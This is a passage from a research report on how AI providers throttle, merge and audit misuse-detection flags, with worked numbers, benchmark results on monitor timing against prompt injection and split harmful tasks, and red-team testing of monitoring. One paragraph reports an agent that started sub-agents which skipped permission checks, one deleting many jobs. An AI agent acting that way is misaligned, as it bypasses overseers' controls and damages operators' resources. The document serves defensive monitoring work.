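Some small cases will still look unremarkable on both measures, so the company should reserve reviews for them. A small reserve won't help much. In the version with 250 busy businesses, the company would find campaign 2 only 1.2% of the time if it reviewed the 150 largest cases and 50 chosen at random from the rest. Reviewing the 20 largest and 180 at random would raise this to 4.1%. The spammer and campaign 1 take up only two of the reviews given to the largest cases, so the company loses little by reading fewer of those cases.

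It could also favour accounts or groups that nobody has reviewed yet. The 250 businesses would then fill most of the queue on the first day and drop out once reviewers had cleared them. If campaign 2 was still active on the second day, it would be near the top. But a flag of a new kind should put a cleared account back in the queue, because a thief could have taken it over or an employee could have started using it for something else.

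### Accounts and harm categories as keys

Merging flags by account is the best starting point, because a reviewer can open the account, read what surrounds the flags and decide about one customer. *Magnet* provides some evidence that this works. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the simulated attacks, while the two that combined a user's sessions caught 72% and 75%. About 95% of the combined detectors' flags were correct, compared with 96% for the single-session detector, so the gain didn't come from flagging everybody.

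All the attackers in that test kept to one user ID. The defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also assumes this, though the paper acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes such a check, requiring a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The company uses it only in certain situations, such as access to particular capabilities, so many accounts remain easy to create.

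Identity checks also don't help once somebody steals an account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hackers took over the accounts of a Juneteenth event organiser, which Meta then deleted over alleged child exploitation material. Merging flags by account would have put the hackers' activity and the owner's in the same case, under the owner's name.

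Harm category is too broad to be the only basis for merging flags. It would merge the two frauds on the invented day and split a project that involves both fraud and malware. It works better as a second field alongside the account, where it keeps flags for different harms separate, or as a way to send cases to reviewers with the right expertise.

### Similar wording

Merging flags on similarly worded requests could catch campaigns that spread their requests over many accounts. Each of campaign 1's accounts has only two flags, but 600 requests for nearly the same scam message would stand out if software compared them.

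Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well this works when a company has no other way to connect the accounts. Khilar planted distillation campaigns of 50 accounts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusually similar in topic, compared with groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks. On 17 weeks of data kept aside for testing, versions of the monitor caught the simplest campaigns 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none.

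But ordinary users also ask similar questions. Hundreds of students can bring the same homework problem to an AI model before a deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Khilar simulated a harmless team running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, and the team set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a distillation campaign did. Khilar concludes that such a monitor can pick out a campaign only when no harmless group looks more coordinated that week.

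Mistaken flags could make this harder, because they tend to cluster too. Anthropic's classifiers mistakenly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players, whose messages would be grouped together for their similar wording even though the players had no connection to each other.

The campaign's share of the accounts examined also matters. In the main tests, campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of those the monitor examined. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. On the invented day, campaign 1 makes up 5.7% of the flagged accounts but would be a tiny share of all the company's accounts. Searching only flagged accounts would therefore make the campaign easier to detect, but would miss any members that hadn't been flagged.

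When one version of the monitor did find a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it picked out belonged to that campaign, but it picked out only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A reviewer could use those accounts as a lead, but banning them and closing the case would leave most of the campaign running.

Comparing wording may not help at all with a campaign like Moonshot's, which forwarded real customers' questions. Some groups also vary their material on purpose. According to Anthropic, the studio behind the fake dating apps gave its more than 20 app variants different internal names to defeat app stores' similarity checks.

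### Payment and network details

Paying for 40 accounts with the same bank card is stronger evidence that they are connected than similar questions are. Payment and network details can also link accounts that do different jobs for one group, such as writing scam emails and fixing malware.

These details seem to work best when combined with wording. When Khilar assumed that other evidence had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for similar accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. The test was favourable because the software was given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with knowledge of the test data. Still, the result suggests that it is sensible for investigators to start with a few solid links and then look for accounts that behave alike.

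A shared detail is weaker evidence that accounts are working together when many other people share it. A whole office may use one internet address, and thousands of strangers may use one proxy, a service that passes on traffic and hides where it came from. The account that produced the orthopoxvirus grant application logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. That was a good reason to look more closely, but it didn't mean the reseller's customers were working with the farm. Some of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections, so banning those addresses could also affect the people living there.

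A company can allow for this by giving a link less weight the more accounts share it. A card used by only 40 accounts is strong evidence of a connection, but an address those accounts share with 4,000 others is weak evidence unless the 40 also have something rarer in common. Administrators using Google's security product can do a crude version of this by excluding common details from grouping.

### Time

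Grouping flags by time alone doesn't work, because the invented company gets about 417 flags an hour, mostly from people with no connection to each other. Time becomes useful when combined with another detail. If 40 accounts send similar requests within the same few seconds every morning, a program is probably running all of them.

Deciding how long flags should stay connected is harder. A short suppression window limits how much new activity it can hide, but a case that closes just as quickly will separate the early signs of a slow campaign from the later ones. If each day's flags had formed a new case, a reviewer might have seen the status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi without seeing the plan that ChatGPT had refused to help with two weeks earlier.

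A company can avoid this by using two periods. It could hold back notices about identical repeats for, say, an hour, but add every flag to a case that stays open for months. Privacy rules may require it to delete the conversations while the case is still open. It could then keep a record of each flag's account, category and time. That record would take little space and reveal less than the conversations, but it would still be customer data, and reviewers would find it harder to judge without the text.

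### When linking joins strangers

Merging flags across accounts, unlike merging within one account, risks putting strangers in the same case. Suppose one account shares a bank card with a second, and the second shares an office network with a third. Software that follows every link will group all three, although the first and third have nothing in common.

The base-rate problem applies to links as well as flags. Suppose campaign 1's 300 accounts are hidden among a million others, and a linking rule connects 90% of them along with 0.1% of the others. The case will contain 270 accounts from the fraud ring and about 1,000 unrelated accounts. If the company applies the rule only to the 5,302 flagged accounts, it will connect the same 270 and about five unrelated accounts. But those five will look especially guilty, because each has both a false flag and a false link.

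On YouTube, a link between channels can lead to a ban. Under YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, someone whose channel the company has closed may not use any other channel, including existing ones. The company therefore uses both software and people to look for related channels, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*.

In November 2025 YouTube closed a channel with 350,000 subscribers run by a creator known as Enderman. According to Search Engine Journal, Enderman said an automated system had linked the channel to an unrelated banned account. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* adds that Enderman's second channel had received a notice about a link to a channel with three copyright strikes, and that YouTube later reinstated the creator. A correct link can also lead to a bad decision. YouTube apologised to another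 creator after closing their channel, which had over 100,000 subscribers, because of a comment they had written on a different account at age 13.

YouTube says such mistakes are rare. That month it reviewed hundreds of complaints on social media, along with the channels involved, and upheld the vast majority of its decisions. It didn't say how many complaints were about links between channels.

There is even less evidence for AI companies. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. Users made 398,000 appeals against bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or handled appeals more generously, and the figures don't show how many of the reversed bans involved links to other accounts.

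Khilar recommends that a person review such cases before a company takes action. This may not be enough if the reviewer simply trusts the link. People also may not make fewer mistakes than software. Constantin reports that Meta told The New York Times its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, though these figures don't single out linking errors either.

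Companies can also limit the damage from a mistake. Google says that misusing Gemini or its coding tool Antigravity leads to a warning and then the loss of that service only, so somebody wrongly accused of AI misuse shouldn't lose their email. A linked case could record which detail connected each account, so that reviewers can remove one account and keep the rest of the case.

Checking a sample of the accounts wouldn't be enough to justify banning all of them. If reviewers read 20 of the 300 accounts in a case and found that all 20 belonged to the fraud ring, as many as 40 of the others could plausibly have no connection to it. Reading every account would take one person about 25 hours at five minutes each. In the meantime, the company could ban the accounts whose own messages show clear fraud and restrict the others only where it has a specific reason to suspect them.

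## How can a provider check what its limits hide?

The invented example in the last section listed every campaign, so it was easy to see which merging rules hid one. A real company has no such list. It can count the flags it holds back, but it needs different measures and some deliberate tests to find out whether a campaign was among them.

### Why volume is the wrong measure

Campaign recall is the share of distinct campaigns for which a person reviews at least one flag in time to act. A company also needs to know how much time passes between a campaign's first flag and the first human review of any of its flags, and how many reviews its staff do for each true case they find.

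Suppose a month's 10,000 flags include two large campaigns with 500 flags each and eight small ones with two flags each. Each campaign uses one account of its own. The other 8,984 flags are false and come from 990 accounts. Reviewers can read only 1,000 flags, so the company has to remove the other 90%. It could send reviewers 1,000 flags chosen at random, or only the first flag from each account.

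| Result | 1,000 flags at random | First flag from each account |
|---|---|---|
| Flags removed | 90% | 90% |
| True flags reviewed | About 102 | 10 |
| Campaigns found | About 3.5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Campaign recall | 35% | 100% |
| Reviews per campaign found | About 284 | 100 |

The two rules shorten the queue equally. Somebody who counted true flags would prefer the random rule, which keeps ten times as many of them but loses most of the small campaigns. (The account rule does this well only because the harmless accounts have about nine flags each. If every false flag came from a different account, the rule would leave 8,994 flags.)

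An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its own models. One set of AI monitors looks for bad behaviour by Claude, and a second stage filters out common false alarms, leaving researchers about 50 records a week to read. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. A company that looked only at the drop in false positives would miss this loss. thezvi argues that the loss may be tolerable if it is random, since enough true positives remain to reveal a problem, but not if it follows a pattern.

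Average delays can mislead too. Suppose reviewers reach five campaigns 1, 1, 2, 20 and 30 hours after the first flag, an average of nearly 11 hours. If a new throttle hides the last two, the average drops to 80 minutes, because a campaign that nobody reviews has no delay to count. A safer measure is the share of all campaigns reviewed within a deadline, such as 24 hours, with those never reviewed counted as failures. In this example, the throttle lowers that share from four out of five to three out of five.

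The number of reviews per case has the same weakness. In the example above, a company that reviewed only the two busiest accounts would need just one review per campaign it found, which looks very good, but it would miss the other eight campaigns.

### Replaying known campaigns

The easiest test uses campaigns that the company has already investigated. Software replays all the flags from the days those campaigns were active, including flags unrelated to them, through the proposed throttle in their original order. Staff then count the campaigns with at least one flag that would have reached a reviewer. The unrelated flags are needed because a cap on the whole queue might drop a flag on a busy day but pass it on a quiet one. Once the company has assembled the records, it can test many different keys and windows with little extra work.

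The weak point of a replay is the choice of campaigns, since a company mostly knows about the noisy ones. In an earlier example, a company caught 80 of 100 noisy campaigns and 10 of 100 quiet ones. A throttle that kept every noisy campaign and hid every quiet one would show 89% recall in a replay of those 90 cases, but its real recall would be 50% if all 200 campaigns had raised flags.

Reporting the results by size would expose this failure, because the throttle would keep all 80 noisy campaigns and none of the quiet ones. Cases from outside tips are especially useful because the company found them without relying on its own flags.

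A replay also can't show how reviewers and attackers would have reacted. If a reviewer had banned an account after its first flag, the later flags wouldn't exist, and the attacker might have come back with a different method. If an older throttle permanently discarded some flags, the company can test the new throttle only on the flags the old one let through.

### When the first flag comes too early

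A replay counts a campaign as found if a single flag gets through, but that flag also has to give the reviewer a reason to act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* offers some evidence on this, because it measured when monitors raise their first flag. Its benchmark consists of about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, someone hides a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection).

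In one of the split tasks, the agent at message 14 drafts a phishing email to steal people's passwords. It commits to sending the email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the completed act, here between messages 25 and 68.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did very well on AUROC, the usual measure, scoring about 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Their timing on split tasks was much worse. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, most set-ups flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful split tasks at some point. But even at the thresholds that gave the best timing, the first flag came in the right period in only 14% to 50% of those tasks.

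Almost all of the shortfall came from flags that were too early. The researchers looked at 21 of these and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. One came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

An early flag is a bigger problem for software that blocks the agent than for a reviewer, who may open the conversation an hour later and read what has happened since. Some flags were only slightly early, and a grace period of four messages raised the scores of five set-ups by 14 to 27 percentage points. AI models decided where the harm began in the split tasks, and these boundaries are rough. Two models that labelled the same 40 conversations chose exactly the same message only about two-thirds of the time.

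The benchmark doesn't test throttling, but it suggests a problem with any rule that lets through only the first flag. Suppose a monitor flags message 10 of the password theft, when little has happened yet, and a suppression window holds back the flags on messages 25 and 68. A reviewer who opens the first flag right away will probably dismiss it, and nobody will see the strong evidence that comes later. The monitors in the benchmark score suspicion from 1 to 10, so a throttle could let a repeat through when its score is well above that of the flag already reviewed. This would work much like Splunk's dynamic throttling, but based on severity instead of variety.

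The 10% limit also allows far more false positives than people could review. At the hypothetical company with 100 million conversations a day, it would allow about 10 million false positives a day, which would take about 104,000 reviewers to check. A stricter limit couldn't improve the timing scores, because they already use each monitor's best threshold within the 10% limit.

Those thresholds made the results look a little too good, because the researchers picked them using the test data. When they picked the thresholds on separate data, the timing scores on split tasks for monitors running on Gemma, one of Google's models, fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A company that tunes its throttle on the same campaigns it later replays will also get inflated results, so it should set some campaigns aside for the final test.

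### Planting test campaigns

A company can also stage its own misuse campaigns. Staff open test accounts, send requests that should raise flags, and follow each campaign through the monitor, the throttle and the queue to see where it is missed. Reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests until they have made a decision, but someone has to step in before they report a test account to the police.

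The planted campaigns need to come in several sizes. A throttle that passes 10% of flags at random will almost always pass at least one flag from a 100-flag campaign, but the chance falls to 65% for a ten-flag campaign and 10% for a single flag. A company that planted only large campaigns would give this throttle a near-perfect score. The spread of flags across accounts also matters. A rule that passes one flag per account will pass only one of 30 flags from a single account, but all 30 if each comes from a different account.

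If reviewers find all 20 planted campaigns of a given size, the true miss rate for such campaigns could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, they would have to find about 60 out of 60. But 60 campaigns of three flags each add only 180 flags to the queue, so a provider can test how often it misses small campaigns with little extra review work.

Its main weakness is that testers plant only what they can think of, so outside testers can help. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how a staff member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

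Planted requests can also reveal that a monitor isn't running. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, recommends regularly sending each filter a request it should catch and treating the filter as broken if the request gets through. This might have shortened the eleven-month fault in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms. The fault stopped flags from being recorded, so anyone watching the flags couldn't have distinguished a broken filter from a platform without misuse. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access during that time.

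A tester would still have had to plant the request in the right place. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, hadn't considered these platforms a source of risk, so a testing programme based on it would probably have skipped them. The deliberate exercises on the same systems could also have exposed the fault if somebody had checked whether the dangerous requests raised flags.

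Anthropic itself concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Reading a random sample

Replays and planted tests can cover only the kinds of campaign someone has already thought of. To look for other kinds, reviewers can read a random sample of the flags the throttle held back.

Suppose they read 3,000 suppressed flags and none is a missed threat. If a share *p* of all suppressed flags were threats, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be

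(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *n* = 3,000, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% among a million suppressed flags would still mean 1,000 missed threats.

That calculation assumes reviewers recognise every threat they read. If they missed 30%, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were rarest, the upper limit would rise to about 0.14%, or 1,400 flags. Reading the sample would take one person about 31 working days at five minutes a flag.

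For a single campaign, the chance of discovery depends on how many flags it has among the million:

| Suppressed flags from the campaign | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 0.9% | About 632,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |

So random audits can't rule out small campaigns. To be fairly sure of catching one with three flags, like the hospital fraud in the 10,000-flag example, reviewers would have to read nearly two-thirds of the flags the throttle held back, which would largely defeat its purpose.

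Audits are much better at measuring common mistakes than rare ones. If 30 of the 3,000 audited flags are real threats, the company learns that its throttle hides roughly 10,000 real threats in every million flags it holds back, and it can examine what the 30 have in common.

Reviewers can improve their odds by looking where a mistake is most likely. Suppose 10,000 of the million suppressed flags differ noticeably from the flag that opened their suppression window, for instance by scoring much higher. If all 3,000 reviews go to this group, the chance of catching a three-flag campaign within it rises from 0.9% to 66%. Reviewers would then miss any campaign entirely outside the group, so some reviews should still go to the other flags.

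Sampling before the monitoring stage causes the same difficulty. One monitor Anthropic uses on its own staff's traffic checks only 0.2% of certain exchanges in which Claude uses tools. If an incident spanned ten such exchanges, each sampled independently at that rate, the monitor would have only about a 2% chance of checking any of them.

### Keeping enough to look again

A company can repeat these checks later only if it has kept the records. Anthropic, for example, could review the traffic on the contractor platforms afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts. It judged that the fault was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

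In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose use of Claude was not covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but as ai.rud.is points out, the company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

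A company has to keep its records long enough to check them. If Anthropic had deleted the contractor transcripts after 30 days, and the exchanges were spread evenly over the eleven months, only about 12 million of the 133 million would have been left to check. Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers exempts conversations in a safety investigation, but a flag that the software never recorded can't lead to an investigation.

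Many customers would prefer no storage at all. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* on 9 June 2026, for organisations whose conversations it had previously not kept. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", according to a passage from its risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic still considered storage essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

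The customers' objections were partly practical. Anthropic says that businesses have to tell their own clients about every additional company that holds their data, and may have to change contracts.

Audits also intrude on people's privacy. If fewer than one suppressed flag in 1,000 is a real threat, nearly all of the 3,000 flags in a sample concern people who did nothing seriously wrong, and reviewers have to read their conversations to find that out. Anthropic's limits on opening business customers' conversations, described earlier, might allow an audit of suppressed flags. But they wouldn't let staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find out what the monitors missed, unless the customer asked in writing.

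Replays need much less private information. A company could delete the conversations after 30 days and still test a new throttle on years of old flags, as long as it kept each flag's account, rule and time, along with a record of which flags belonged to known campaigns.

Having the customer store the conversations avoids some of the objections but changes who can run the checks. Anthropic's system for this, which sends flags to the customer's own reviewers, entered public beta in November 2026. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the stored conversations, and the cases that customers receive contain no prompts or responses.

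Anthropic could still plant campaigns through test accounts under this arrangement, but only the customer's staff could read the conversations behind a sample of suppressed flags. To draw that sample, the staff would first need a list of the flags the system suppressed, and neither Anthropic nor Pogorelec mentions one.

Customers can feed these cases into the software that their security operations center uses for other alerts. Suppression rules in that software could hold back a case that Anthropic's system had passed on, and Anthropic might never know. To find out whether a person would see a planted campaign, Anthropic would therefore have to run the test all the way through to the customer's analysts, with the customer's agreement.
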